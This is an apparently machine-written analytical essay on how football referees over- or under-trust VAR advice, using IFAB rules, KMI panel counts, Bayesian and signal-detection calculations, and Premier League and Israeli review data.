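# Over-trust and under-trust in automated decision aids: the case of referees and video review

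## The referee, the replay and the advice

A decision aid is a system that offers a judgement, or evidence for one, to a person who makes the final decision. Radiologists, pilots and, increasingly, sports officials use such aids. People over-trust an aid when they believe it is more reliable than it is, and so defer to it when their own judgement was better. They under-trust it when they believe it is less reliable than it is, and so dismiss it when it was correct. Psychologists and engineers studied both errors in cockpits and control rooms long before anyone studied them in football. Sport is a convenient setting for this research because the official makes a first call in public before receiving the advice, and people then argue for days about who was right.

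In football, the decision aid is the video assistant referee (VAR), an official who checks replays in a video room and can recommend that the referee review a call. The International Football Association Board (IFAB), which writes the laws of the game, added VARs to the laws in 2018.

### One review from start to finish

In May 2026 West Ham were a goal down to Arsenal when Callum Wilson scored in the fifth minute of stoppage time. The referee, Chris Kavanagh, gave the goal, as Gardner reported in *Ref and VAR praised for 'really good teamwork'*. The VAR, Darren England, then checked the footage, as VARs do for every goal.

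In the transcript in Sports Illustrated's *Released VAR Audio of Disallowed West Ham Goal*, England sounds unsure at first. He saw West Ham's Pablo reach across the goalkeeper, David Raya, and hold down his left arm. From another angle the hold looked less serious to him, and he noticed that Raya still got a hand to the ball. His assistant was worried that Arsenal players were grappling too, Leandro Trossard with Pablo and Declan Rice with a West Ham defender behind them. England asked for a split screen. He eventually told Kavanagh that he was recommending a review for a possible foul on the goalkeeper, and that there were other incidents to look at.

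At the pitch-side monitor, England described the hold, and Kavanagh agreed that he could see it. England then brought up Trossard. Kavanagh asked what he was supposed to be looking at, then dismissed it ("That's nothing"). Rice's grab came after the foul on Raya, so Kavanagh spent little time on it. He penalised Pablo and disallowed the goal. The review took five minutes.

So in one visit to the monitor, Kavanagh accepted one of the VAR's suggestions and rejected another. This small detail is evidence against the idea that a referee either trusts his VAR or doesn't.

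Howard Webb, the head of professional refereeing in England, said that the hold was "categorically" a foul and that the crowd of players had made it hard for Kavanagh to see. If so, Kavanagh had a good reason to give way, since the video referee, England, could see something he could not. But Webb is in charge of both men. The Premier League's Key Match Incidents (KMI) panel votes on such calls after the match, but it kept its full verdicts private until the 2026/27 season, according to MyJoyOnline. The case that the reversal was correct therefore rests mostly on Webb and on former referees who agreed with him.

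### What the rules let each official do

If England had found nothing wrong, he would probably have said nothing, which IFAB calls a "silent check". Under IFAB's *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol*, he speaks up when his check indicates a probable "clear and obvious error" or something serious that the officials missed.

The referee must always decide first, as if there were no VAR, and may not leave the question to the video review. IFAB's reasons are practical. Without the rule, officials would become indecisive, reviews would multiply, and nobody would be in the habit of deciding when the technology failed. The rule also helps researchers who study trust, because it puts a judgement on record before the advice arrives, except where the officials missed the incident altogether. Without that record, it would be very hard to say that a referee had given up a correct call.

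Only the referee can start a review, and only he can end it with a decision. The VAR has the same standing as any other assistant. The original call stands unless the video clearly shows a clear and obvious error, so it takes more evidence to change a call than it took to make it. The Premier League sets this bar deliberately high and calls the result "Referee's Call". (Whether the high bar helps is a question about procedure, and a separate one.)

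Whether the referee watches the replay himself depends on the type of question. For a matter of judgement, such as the force of a tackle, he normally goes to the monitor. For a matter of fact, such as whether a foul took place inside the penalty area, he normally relies on what the VAR tells him over the headset. The VAR picks the angle and the speed, though the referee can ask for others. IFAB wants slow motion used only for facts and normal speed for judging intensity. There is some support for this rule, as Angela Schneider and Guanpeng Zhou of Western University cite a study of 88 elite referees who gave harsher punishments after watching in slow motion.

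The list of reviewable calls grew for 2026/27. It already covered goals, penalties, straight red cards and some cases of mistaken identity, but not a sending-off for two yellow cards. That gap became embarrassing in February 2026. Karanasios, Upreti and Iannacci (2026), in *VAR was supposed to take the messy human element out of refereeing*, recount how an Inter Milan player exaggerated a slight touch from a Juventus opponent, who got a second yellow card while the VAR could not intervene. Under IFAB's *Law changes 2026/27* (2026), a VAR may now intervene when a second yellow card was clearly wrong or when the referee has booked a player for something an opponent did. Competitions can choose to add clearly wrong corner kicks, provided the correction is immediate, but the Premier League (2026) does not list them among its checks.

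The new power over second yellow cards lets a VAR challenge one that the referee showed, but not propose one that the referee failed to show. Late in Aston Villa's match against Arsenal in the second round of the season, Villa's Ian Maatsen caught Bruno Guimaraes in the penalty area and the referee gave nothing. The Premier League's *2026 27 KMI Match Round 2 decisions* (2026) records that the panel voted 5–0 that it was a penalty and 5–0 that the VAR should have intervened. The panel also voted 5–0 that Maatsen should have had a second yellow card, but the VAR entry for that decision is "N/A".

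IFAB's *Circular no. 34* (2026) further extends video review, on a trial basis, to an attacking player's offence before a corner or free kick is taken, if the offence affects what follows. Officials at the 2026 World Cup had already used this kind of review to cancel a Norway goal against England, after Erling Haaland pushed an opponent over before the ball was in play. The Premier League has also adopted it.

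### People, machines, and who has the last word

The VAR is a person, and his advice is his opinion of the footage. Other aids in sport are machines. Goal-line technology tracks the ball and signals to the referee's watch when the whole ball has crossed the line. Semi-automated offside technology works out players' positions and sends the result to the VAR and, in its advanced version, directly to the assistant referees.

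Under IFAB's rules, all of these technologies are advisory, and competitions may use them "to assist the referee in making or changing decisions". In practice, their output comes close to binding him. He has almost no evidence with which to challenge a goal-line signal, and for a measured offside in the Premier League he does not go to the monitor. A person is still involved, since the VAR can draw the offside lines by hand when, for example, a crowd of players hides the ball.

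Tennis has gone further. In 2025 Wimbledon replaced its line judges with an electronic system that the umpire cannot overrule while it is working. Nobody on court can over-trust this system in the sense that matters here, because nobody there can choose whether to follow it, so only the organisers who installed it could be over-trusting it.

### Four ways a review can end

When the person does have a choice, the advice is either right or wrong and he either accepts it or rejects it.

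| | Referee accepts | Referee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Right acceptance: he corrects a mistake | Wrong rejection: he keeps an incorrect call |
| Advice is wrong | Wrong acceptance: he gives up a correct call | Right rejection: he keeps a correct call |

On the opening weekend of 2026/27, a referee rightly accepted the VAR's advice after initially failing to send off Aston Villa's Gomes, who had kicked out at Brighton's Rutter after the ball had gone. The VAR intervened, and the referee showed Gomes a red card. In the Premier League's *2026 27 KMI Panel Matchweek 1* (2026), the panel voted 5–0 that the original decision was wrong and 5–0 that the VAR was right.

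Correct rejections of the VAR's advice are harder to identify. In January 2025 the VAR sent Rob Jones to the monitor to consider a red card for Bournemouth's David Brooks. Jones decided that the offence was reckless but not brutal, and showed a yellow. In the Premier League's *Match Officials Mic'd Up*, Webb backed Jones and also called it a good use of VAR. Those judgments are consistent if the VAR meant "you should see this" and not "this is a red card". But a recommendation to look is never quite neutral, because the VAR is supposed to make one only when he thinks there has probably been a serious mistake. The referee therefore walks to the monitor already knowing roughly what his colleague thinks.

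The other two cells are errors, and the West Ham review could have ended in either. If Pablo's arm made no difference to Raya, Kavanagh's reversal was a wrong acceptance. If it did make a difference and Kavanagh had waved it away as he waved away Trossard, that would have been a wrong rejection. Referees at the monitor change their call far more often than they keep it, but that alone doesn't show how many of the changes were mistakes.

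The table records what referees do, but over-trust and under-trust concern what they believe, which can easily differ from what they do. In *Trust in Automation*, John Lee and Katrina See (2004) treat trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one is exposed to the consequences. Reliance is the act of going along with the agent. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not guarantee it, because workload and confidence in one's own ability also affect reliance. A referee might privately think the VAR is wrong but change his call anyway, relying without trust, because refusing in front of a full stadium is unpleasant. Another might think highly of the VAR but refuse because he had a perfect view from five metres.

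Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the aid can do. Over-trust and under-trust are the two forms of poor calibration. One wrong acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a referee over-trusts the VAR, since even an excellent VAR sometimes gives wrong advice, and a well-calibrated referee will sometimes accept it.

The older terms "misuse" and "disuse" describe conduct. In *Humans and Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997) use "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting automation that would have helped. A tired operator who stops checking a usually reliable instrument is misusing it in this sense, though the word need not be an accusation. The standard example of disuse is the alarm that staff switch off after too many false warnings.

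Both papers are about machines, so applying them to a VAR, who is a person, takes some care. A referee's opinion of his VAR includes his opinion of a colleague, with whom he may swap jobs next week. The papers' vocabulary fits offside technology better.

### What makes advice right

Everything in the table depends on knowing which advice was right, which is fairly easy for some calls. In the Villa–Arsenal match the referee gave a penalty for a foul by Maatsen on Bukayo Saka, the VAR reported that the foul took place just outside the area, and the panel backed the change 5–0. The panel judged 56 incidents in the first two rounds of the season, and the VAR overturned the call in four of them. Three of those four depended on where a player was standing or where a foul took place, and the fourth, the Gomes red card, was a matter of judgement.

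Even measurements involve a convention. A Newcastle goal against Tottenham stood because the margin fell within the "thicker lines" used for offside, and close calls within them go to the attacker. Sometimes no measurement is possible. Before a Newcastle goal against Arsenal, the officials ruled that Joe Willock had kept the ball in play. The Premier League explains that the goal stood because the VAR could find no replay that settled whether the ball had gone out.

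Whether a challenge was a foul can't be measured, and the closest thing to a correct answer is a panel's vote. The Premier League's KMI panel consists of three former players or coaches, one person from the league and one from Pro Ref, which is responsible for refereeing in England. They watch the clips together, discuss them and vote by simple majority on whether the referee's call was correct. If they decide it was not, they vote again on whether the mistake was clear and obvious enough for the VAR to intervene.

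The two votes can conflict. When Leeds's Bogle trod on the foot of Brentford's Schade, the referee gave no penalty and the VAR did not intervene. The panel voted 4–1 that it was a penalty, but 3–2 that the VAR was right not to intervene. If the VAR had recommended a review and the referee had kept his decision, his rejection of the advice would have been wrong on the merits of the foul but right by the standard he is supposed to apply at the monitor. Anyone who counts errors has to choose between these two tests beforehand, and the totals will depend on the choice.

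For some incidents, the VAR would let either call stand. In October 2026 Newcastle's Sven Botman escaped a red card for a tackle on Nicolas Jackson. Webb said the VAR was right not to intervene and would probably have let a red card stand too, according to Goal's *Referees boss Howard Webb explains why Sven Botman escaped red card*. In such cases the referee's first call decides the outcome, because neither call is an error for the VAR to correct.

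Even a unanimous panel does not always settle a dispute. In November 2026 the referee sent off Manchester United's Leny Yoro after eight minutes at Liverpool for denying Alexander Isak a clear chance to score. The KMI panel unanimously supported both the referee's decision and the VAR's choice not to intervene, as Gott reported in *'Shocked and Furious'*. An independent Football Association commission reviewed the same challenge and rescinded the card. Webb conceded in Pulse Nigeria's *Howard Webb insists Leny Yoro red card decision correct* (2026) that the call was "a little bit debatable", though "certainly not clearly wrong". The dispute was over whether Isak would have reached the ball before the goalkeeper, and no replay could have shown what would have happened.

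## When a referee should defer

We can't say that a referee trusts the VAR too much until we know how much trust the VAR deserves. That depends on how often referees get these calls wrong, how often the VAR notices, and how often the VAR objects to a correct call. It also depends on how much worse it is to overturn a correct call than to let a wrong one stand.

### What the accuracy figures cover

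The best-known figures come from *Video assistant referees (VAR)* (Spitz and colleagues, 2021), which covers 2,195 competitive matches in 13 countries. VARs checked 9,732 incidents, leading to 795 reviews. The referee went to the monitor in 534 of these and relied on what the VAR told him in the other 261. Accuracy rose from 92.1% for the referees' first decisions to 98.3% after the VAR's involvement.

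The first figure can't cover every decision a referee makes in a match, although an article from Western University describes it as how often referees "got calls right". IFAB estimates that officials make hundreds of decisions in a match, and the VARs in this study checked four or five. The percentages can't describe only the 795 reviewed calls either, since it would be very odd if referees had been right in 92% of the cases that looked bad enough to review.

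The remaining possibility is that the figure covers only the checked incidents. When FIFA publicised similar results from Belgium's KU Leuven in March 2018 (a rise from 93% to 98.8%), it described them as the accuracy of "reviewable decisions". The arithmetic also fits this reading. If 7.9% of four or five calls per match are wrong, referees make about one serious mistake every three matches. *Implementation of the Video Assistant Referee (VAR) as a Career Change-Event* (Samuel, Galily and colleagues, 2020) reports the same estimate from IFAB's early trials.

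Walker, Staniforth and colleagues (2026) explain in *Psychology at the screen* that Spitz and colleagues had between five and ten referees judge the decisions on checked incidents and left out the "grey zone", where the judges disagreed. This was sensible, because accuracy means little where there is no agreed answer. But Karanasios and colleagues point out that even the best-informed experts often disagree about fouls, penalties and handballs, so the study left out many of the calls where a referee would most want to know whether to defer. IFAB also helped to fund the research, and the matches date from 2016 to 2018, when VAR was new.

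The rise to 98.3% is also a net figure. It means 62 fewer mistakes per 1,000 checked calls after review than before it. The VARs and referees might have corrected 62 mistakes and reversed no correct calls, or corrected 72 mistakes and reversed ten correct calls. The percentages would be the same either way, so they support the claim that VAR improved decisions overall but don't show how often a referee wrongly deferred.

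### How much a flag is worth

Here, a "flagged" call is one that the VAR recommends changing or reviewing, not one for which an assistant referee raises a flag. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the probability that a flagged call is wrong.

At Spitz's error rate, 79 of every 1,000 checked calls are wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the VAR flags 80% of the wrong calls and 1% of the 921 right ones. He then flags about 63 wrong calls and about 9 right ones, so even before the referee sees any footage, a flagged call has about an 87% chance of being wrong. Of the 928 calls that the VAR lets pass, about 16 are wrong, or fewer than 2%.

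So the referee should walk to the monitor expecting to find that he made a mistake, which isn't weakness if the VAR is as good as this one.

The result is sensitive to the 1% of right calls that the VAR flags, because right calls outnumber wrong ones by nearly twelve to one. If the VAR flagged 3% of right calls instead, a flagged call would be wrong only 70% of the time.

The chance that a flagged call is wrong depends just as much on how likely the referee was to be wrong before the flag. The 7.9% is an average over all calls, and a referee often knows whether he had a good view of this one. If he was five metres away with a clear view, and gets only 2% of such calls wrong, the same flag from the same VAR means a 62% chance of error. If a crowd of players blocked his view, and he gets 30% of such calls wrong, the chance is 97%. Kavanagh was in something like the second position when he gave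 West Ham's goal against Arsenal, if Webb was right about what he could see. A referee can therefore give the same advice more weight on some calls than on others without being inconsistent.

Samuel and colleagues obtained real counts for Israel's top division, covering its first 212 matches with VAR. The referees made 89 serious errors on the pitch. The VARs intervened correctly in 78 of these cases and missed the other 11. They also intervened 20 times when they should not have. So they caught 88% of the errors, more than the VAR in the example, but only 80% of their interventions were correct. The counts came from the manager of the Israeli VAR project, so the refereeing body was assessing its own performance.

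Those averages don't show how much the VARs' accuracy changed over about a year. Israel had trained its officials in six months, half the time IFAB recommended, and in the 30 pilot matches the VARs were right in 7 of 11 interventions. In the last 47 matches they were right in 18 of 20. These numbers are small, but they illustrate a difficulty with calibration. A referee who learned to be wary of the VAR during the pilot was right to be, but he would have been too wary by the following spring if he hadn't changed his mind.

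### What a wrongful change costs

An 87% chance of error might seem enough to settle the matter. Whether it does depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes.

Let p be the probability that the original call was wrong. If the referee keeps it, he leaves an error standing with probability p. If he changes it, he spoils a correct call with probability 1 − p. Count an error left standing as costing 1 and a wrongful change as costing k. The expected cost of keeping the call is then p, and the expected cost of changing it is k(1 − p). Changing is the better choice when

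p > k/(1 + k).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, k is 1 and the referee should change any call that is more likely wrong than right. If a wrongful change is three times as bad, he needs to be 75% sure. If it is nine times as bad, he needs to be 90% sure, so the illustrative flag, at 87%, is not enough by itself. The flag alone is enough only if k is below about 6.9.

IFAB wants k to be above 1. During the trials it told officials to ask ["was the decision clearly wrong?"] rather than whether it was correct. The current protocol keeps that standard but gives no number for "clearly", so k = 9 is a guess. The formula also simplifies the standard, because "clearly wrong" can refer to how sure the officials are or to how bad the mistake was, and the formula covers only the first.

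There are reasons to set a high bar for changing a call. Every change stops the match and overrules a referee who was standing near the incident. People also seem to forgive an honest mistake made at full speed more readily than one made in a room full of screens. One of the Israeli referees told Samuel and colleagues that a VAR had "zero room for errors", while errors on the pitch were tolerated more. But another said the media would be much less tolerant of a referee who watched the replay and still kept a wrong call. Wrongly keeping a call at the monitor may therefore hurt the referee more than wrongly changing it, so the formula may give a different answer for his career than for the game.

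The Israeli counts show how much depends on k. Without VAR, all 89 errors would have stood. If the referees had followed every intervention, they would have corrected 78 errors and spoiled 20 correct calls, assuming that each incorrect intervention concerned a correct call. With the 11 errors that the VARs missed, that would have left 31 wrong decisions. The referees actually rejected some of the advice, wrongly keeping 9 calls and wrongly changing 3. With the same 11 missed errors, that left 23 wrong decisions.

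With k at 1, obedience would have been far better than having no VAR, and the referees' own judgement was slightly better still. With k at 9, the 20 spoiled calls would count as 180, and total obedience would have had a weighted error count of 191, more than twice the 89 for no VAR. The count for the referees' actual decisions would have been 47. The case for letting the referee refuse is therefore modest if only accuracy matters, and very strong if IFAB is right that wrongful changes are a much worse mistake.

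In the illustrative case, the replay only has to raise the probability that the call was wrong from 87% to 90%. For that, what the referee sees on the monitor needs to be 1.3 times as probable if his call was wrong as if it was right. Without the flag, he would have started from 7.9% and needed evidence about 105 times as probable. If he expects the replay to convince him without counting the flag, he is ignoring most of what he knows. This calculation assumes that the replay gives him information the flag did not already include.

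### Two judges and one set of pictures

Signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1940s, can measure what a second judge adds. It assumes that each judge forms an impression of how much an incident looks like, say, a foul. Fouls produce stronger impressions on average than fair challenges, but the two ranges overlap. The judge's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations of the impressions. A judge with a d′ of 0 is guessing. At 1.5, he is right about 77% of the time if fouls and fair challenges are equally common and he favors neither answer.

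Sensitivity is separate from threshold, which is how strong an impression a judge needs before he says "foul". Two VARs with the same sensitivity can therefore deserve different amounts of deference. The VAR who flags 80% of wrong calls and 1% of right ones has a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.2. If he keeps that sensitivity but becomes stricter, flagging only one right call in 1,000, he catches about 53% of the wrong calls, and 98% of the calls he flags are wrong. If he instead flags more readily, including 5% of right calls, he catches 94% of the wrong calls, but only 62% of the calls he flags are wrong.

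According to Samuel and colleagues, clubs and the media in Israel wanted VARs to intervene more readily than UEFA, European football's governing body, did. An Israeli referee who also worked in UEFA matches would have had good reason to defer to the VAR more in those matches than in domestic ones.

How much two judges achieve together depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If their errors are independent, the best possible combination has a sensitivity of

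d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²),

a formula that Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, take from earlier work on combining detectors. Two judges at 1.5 reach 2.12, which would make them right about 86% of the time under the same conditions.

To see why, suppose the two judges add their impressions together. The distance between fouls and fair challenges doubles, from 1.5 to 3. The spread grows only by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, because one judge's errors often cancel the other's. Dividing 3 by √2 gives about 2.12.

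If the two judges tend to err in the same direction, their errors cancel less. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the spread of the sum is √3, or 1.73, and 3 divided by 1.73 is also 1.73. The pair would then be right about 81% of the time, so the correlation removes more than half of the gain in accuracy from adding the second judge. With a correlation of 1, the second judge adds nothing, even if he agrees confidently.

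The referee's judgment at the monitor is not independent of the VAR's. Under IFAB's protocol, the VAR has already described the replay to him and chosen how to show it. An angle that makes a light touch look like a trip can mislead them both, and so can slow motion. They also share the same cameras, so if none of them caught the moment of contact, the referee won't see it either. Asking for another angle is his main way of getting evidence that the VAR did not choose, but he has to think of it while the stadium waits.

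Agreement at the monitor is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Kavanagh said he could see the hold on Raya after England had described it to him, so his observation was not independent of England's.

The referee's first view of the incident is much closer to independent. He saw it live, from a position that no camera shared, before anyone had told him what to look for. His view may have been poor, but its faults differ from those of the replay. At the monitor, he should therefore check whether the replay accounts for what he remembers seeing. If he discards that memory and judges the clip afresh, he gives up most of what he could add to the VAR's judgement. For example, a referee who remembers seeing the defender touch the ball has a reason to ask for another angle if the one on the screen doesn't show the touch.

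An aid that gives only a yes or no also loses some information, because its alert doesn't distinguish a blatant foul from a marginal one. Meyer and Kuchar calculated that when a person and an aid each have a d′ of 1, the best combined d′ is about 1.3, compared with 1.41 if the aid could pass on everything it had measured. Their approximation gives a combined d′ of 1.96 when each has a d′ of 1.5. A VAR can do better than a simple alert because he can tell the referee how sure he is and why.

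In Meyer and Kuchar's calculations, combining two judges helps most when they are about equally good. A person with a d′ of 1 can reach at most 2.06 with an aid whose d′ is 2, and 1.08 with an aid whose d′ is 0.5. In both cases the weaker judge adds almost nothing. This is a reason not to send the referee to the monitor for a measured offside. His opinion of where an attacker's shoulder was is so much less accurate than the measurement that weighting the two perfectly would barely improve the result, and weighting them carelessly could easily make it worse. He and the VAR are probably closer in ability when judging the force of a tackle, so his opinion is worth having there.

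### Bad outcomes and bad policies

Even a referee who weighs everything correctly will sometimes overturn a correct call. The table shows what happens to the roughly 72 flagged calls from the illustrative 1,000 under four policies. In the middle two rows, the referee studies the replay with a d′ of 1.5 and applies the cost rule perfectly. The calculation assumes that his reading of the replay is independent of the flag, which favors him.

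| Policy | Mistakes corrected | Wrong rejections | Wrong acceptances | Final accuracy, all 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change every flagged call | 63 | 0 | 9 | 97.5% |
| Look, then decide with k = 1 | 62 | 1 | 6 | 97.6% |
| Look, then decide with k = 9 | 45 | 18 | 2 | 96.5% |
| Keep every call | 0 | 63 | 0 | 92.1% |

When k is 1, the ideal referee wrongly accepts the VAR's advice about six times. Each of those calls would look bad on television, and a commentator might say he had given in to the VAR. But he could make fewer of these errors only by demanding more evidence before changing a call, and the extra mistakes he then left uncorrected would outnumber the correct calls he saved.

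With k at 9, the same referee makes about 18 wrong refusals and only 2 wrong changes. He would look stubborn, but he is doing what a very high bar requires. If wrong changes are much worse than wrong refusals, wrong refusals should outnumber them, so the Israeli referees' 9 wrong refusals and 3 wrong changes don't by themselves show that they under-trusted their VARs.

The last column also shows a problem with judging VAR by accuracy. The k = 9 policy has a lower final accuracy than changing every flagged call, yet it is better by the standard it was meant to meet. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, and IFAB does not. A league that told its referees to maximise a figure like Spitz's 98.3% would be telling them to change calls on weaker evidence.

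Since a single error of either kind proves so little, evidence of over-trust or under-trust has to come from many decisions, and from how the person's behaviour varies with the quality of the advice. Meyer and Kuchar measure this by comparing how much evidence a person demands when the aid has raised an alert with how much they demand when it has not. The ideal gap between these two thresholds is zero for a useless aid and widens as the aid improves. A person whose gap is wider than the ideal over-trusts the aid, and one whose gap is narrower under-trusts it. The consequences of errors and the person's own ability affect where both thresholds lie, but the ideal gap depends only on how good the aid is.

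That makes it possible, at least in a laboratory, to tell a cautious person from a distrustful one. A cautious person demands a lot of evidence with or without an alert, while an alert hardly changes how much evidence a distrustful person demands. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people tended to give good aids too little weight and worthless ones too much. In Meyer and Kuchar's model, someone who over-trusts a poor aid can do worse than he would have done alone, while someone who under-trusts it loses very little. Under-trusting an excellent aid makes the pair perform worse than the aid by itself.

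This measure is much harder to apply to football, because referees rarely review a call that nobody has flagged, and nobody records how sure they were beforehand. Whether the final call was correct also doesn't show if the referee trusted the flag too much or too little. In the illustrative case, a referee who changed every flagged call without looking at the screen would be right 87% of the time, and would usually get the same result as a colleague who had studied every angle.

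## How often referees accept wrong advice and reject right advice

Premier League referees change nearly every call that a VAR asks them to look at again. Walker and colleagues searched Sky Sports' reports of all 1,520 league matches from 2021/22 to 2024/25 and found 250 visits to the monitor. They excluded five because the referee had missed the incident live. Of the other 245 decisions, referees changed 233 (95.1%) and kept 12.

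The researchers recorded only what referees did, not whether they were right to do it, so the figure doesn't measure how easily referees give in.

### Why a high reversal rate proves little

Three leagues with 245 reviews each could all have a reversal rate of about 95%, even if the referees were perfect in the first and useless in the third. In the first, the VARs are right 233 times and wrong 12 times, and the referees spot all 12 mistakes. In the second, the VARs are right 200 times and wrong 45 times, and the referees accept all the right advice along with 33 pieces of wrong advice. In the third, the referees never look at the screen, but keep every twentieth call to seem independent.

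The rate at which referees change their calls after a review can also move in a misleading direction. If VARs recommended reviews only for blatant mistakes, referees would rightly change nearly all of those calls and the rate would go up. If VARs were careless and referees were alert, the rate would go down.

Walker and colleagues also tested whether the outcome of a monitor review depends on the season, the score, the minute, the attendance or whether the decision concerned the home team. They used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the odds of an outcome. None had a statistically significant effect, and they concluded that these factors do not sway referees.

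Twelve kept calls are far too few to support that conclusion. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten cases of the rarer outcome for each effect being estimated, and this model estimated eight effects. For example, the estimated odds of keeping a call were 2.5 times as high when it concerned the home team, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 9.8, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a very large one. The model classified 95.1% of decisions correctly, the same share it would have got right by predicting "changed" every time. The imbalance between the two outcomes hindered the analysis, as acknowledged in the paper.

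Walker and colleagues find it interesting that nine of the 12 calls that referees kept concerned the home team, and suggest that the nearby home crowd may have influenced them. But 60% of all the reviewed decisions concerned the home team, so we would expect about seven of the 12 to do so anyway, and chance alone would produce nine or more about 23% of the time. The category also seems to mix decisions that a home crowd would hate, such as refusing the home side a penalty, with ones that it would want, such as refusing to send off a home player.

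### How laboratories separate the two errors

Laboratory researchers can avoid the main problem because they know the right answer beforehand. In the usual design, a participant gives an initial answer, sees the aid's advice, and then gives a final answer. IFAB's rule that the referee must decide first creates the same sequence in football.

Suppose a participant judges 100 clips, each of which either shows a foul or doesn't, and gets 70 right on his own. The aid disagrees with him on 34 clips. It is right on 24 of these and wrong on the other 10. He switches to the aid's answer on 18 of the 24, and keeps his own answer on 6 of the 10.

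In 24 cases the referee's initial call was wrong and the aid's advice was right. He took the advice in 18 of them, so his rate of correct reliance on the aid is 75%. In 10 cases his initial call was right and the advice was wrong. He resisted the advice in 6 of them, so his rate of correct self-reliance is 60%. His error rates are therefore 25% for wrong rejection and 40% for wrong acceptance. Someone who always obeyed the aid would score 100% for correct reliance and 0% for correct self-reliance, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse.

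Neither rate includes the other 66 clips, on which he and the aid agreed from the start. If he thinks "foul", the aid answers "foul" and he finishes with "foul", he may have trusted the aid completely or ignored it. A researcher who counted how often his final answers matched the aid's would get 88%, which looks like heavy reliance, but 66 of those 88 matches would have happened without any advice. He switched in only 22 of the 34 disagreements, or 65%. This figure is the laboratory equivalent of Walker and colleagues' 95.1%, and it has the same weakness, since it mixes the 18 good switches with the 4 bad ones.

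When the answer is a number, such as a distance, researchers often use the "weight of advice":

(final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer).

A person who first estimates 100, receives advice of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. If the advice is also 100, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, so here too we can't tell from agreement how much the person relied on the advice.

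Neither rate measures trust directly, since a person who sensibly follows a very good aid every time has a self-reliance rate of zero. Researchers can learn more by varying the aid's accuracy and checking whether people change how much they rely on it. They can also make the aid wrong often enough to collect plenty of cases, but an aid that is wrong half the time would make people suspicious in a way that a good VAR would not.

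### The four outcomes in the Premier League

Football has no answer key, but it has the KMI panel. In May 2026 BBC Sport published the panel's totals for the four seasons from 2022/23 to 2025/26. Referees' calls changed 439 times after VAR intervened, and the panel thought 24 of those changes wrong. Referees rejected the VAR's recommendation 12 times, and the panel thought 3 of those rejections wrong. If every other rejection was right, the totals fill in the four outcomes:

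| | Call changed | Call kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 415 | 3 | 418 |
| Wrong recommendation | 24 | 9 | 33 |

The panel also found 85 cases in which the VAR should have intervened but didn't. The table excludes them because the referee had no recommendation to accept or reject.

On these counts, referees accepted 24 of 33 wrong recommendations (73%) and rejected 3 of 418 right ones (0.7%). In the terms used in laboratory studies, their correct reliance on the VAR was 99.3% and their correct self-reliance was 27%. If we treat the incidents as a random sample, the 95% range is roughly 56% to 85% for accepting wrong recommendations and 0.2% to 2.1% for rejecting right ones. Even with so few wrong recommendations, the difference between the two rates is far too large to be due to chance.

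Referees usually accepted a VAR's recommendation when it was wrong, but such cases were rare because the VARs were right in 93% of their recommendations. There were 24 wrong acceptances in 1,520 matches, or about one every 63 matches.

Compared with automatic obedience, referees' right to refuse advice improved nine outcomes and worsened three, a net gain of six correct decisions in four seasons. A supporter who values only accuracy might wonder whether that gain justifies all the monitor reviews. IFAB would give more weight to the nine improvements.

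Referees accepted wrong advice 11 times in 2022/23 and 3 times in 2025/26. The season-by-season figures suggest that something other than referees learning to resist it explains the fall.

| Season | Wrong recommendations | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022/23 | 15 | 11 | 73% |
| 2023/24 | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| 2024/25 | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 2025/26 | 5 | 3 | 60% |

Most of the fall came from VARs giving wrong advice less often. The share of wrong advice that referees accepted may have dropped a little in the last season, but one more acceptance would have raised it to 80%.

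### Good eyes and a low bar

Referees at the monitor seem able to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. They accept 99.3% of the right ones and 73% of the wrong ones, and signal detection theory can convert these rates into a sensitivity and a threshold. The rates correspond to 2.45 and 0.60 on a standard normal curve, and the difference between those values gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8, which is respectable.

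The referees' threshold for changing a call stands out. If the usual assumptions of the theory hold, they changed the call even when what they saw on the replay was up to about 17 times as probable if the original call was right as if it was wrong. This isn't absurd, because they started from a recommendation that was right nearly 13 times as often as it was wrong. Together, these figures imply that referees changed a call once the chance that it was wrong passed about 43%.

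In the earlier cost rule, k is how many times worse a wrongful change is than an error left standing. A bar of 43% implies a k of about 0.8, so the referees behaved as if a wrongful change were slightly less bad than leaving an error standing. This estimate is rough because it depends on only three wrong rejections. With one, k would be about 0.3, and with six it would be about 1.4. All of these values are far below the 9 used earlier to illustrate a high bar.

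Over-trust is one possible reason. A referee who thought wrongly changing a call was nine times as bad as keeping a wrong one would behave this way only if he believed the VAR's recommendations were right more than 99% of the time, and the panel put the figure at 93%. But the counts would be the same if referees judged the VAR's accuracy correctly and were more afraid of keeping a wrong call at the monitor than of wrongly changing one.

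In VAR's first 212 matches in Israel, by contrast, referees accepted only 3 of 20 wrong recommendations (15%) and rejected 9 of 78 right ones (12%). The same calculation gives a d′ of about 2.2, fairly close to the English figure, and a k of about 3. So the Israeli referees may have been only slightly better at spotting bad advice, but much more willing to act on their doubts. They had more reason to doubt, since a fifth of their VARs' recommendations were wrong, compared with 7% in England. The comparison is weakened by the fact that the manager of the VAR project judged the Israeli recommendations, while a panel judged the English ones. Still, it is evidence against applying the 73% figure to referees in general.

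### Calls that don't fit the table

For many of the 439 changes, the referee had nothing to judge, because he relies on the VAR for matters of fact. Walker and colleagues' figures imply about 61 monitor decisions a season, and the panel's totals imply about 113 recommendations, so referees may not have gone to the monitor for nearly half of the recommendations.

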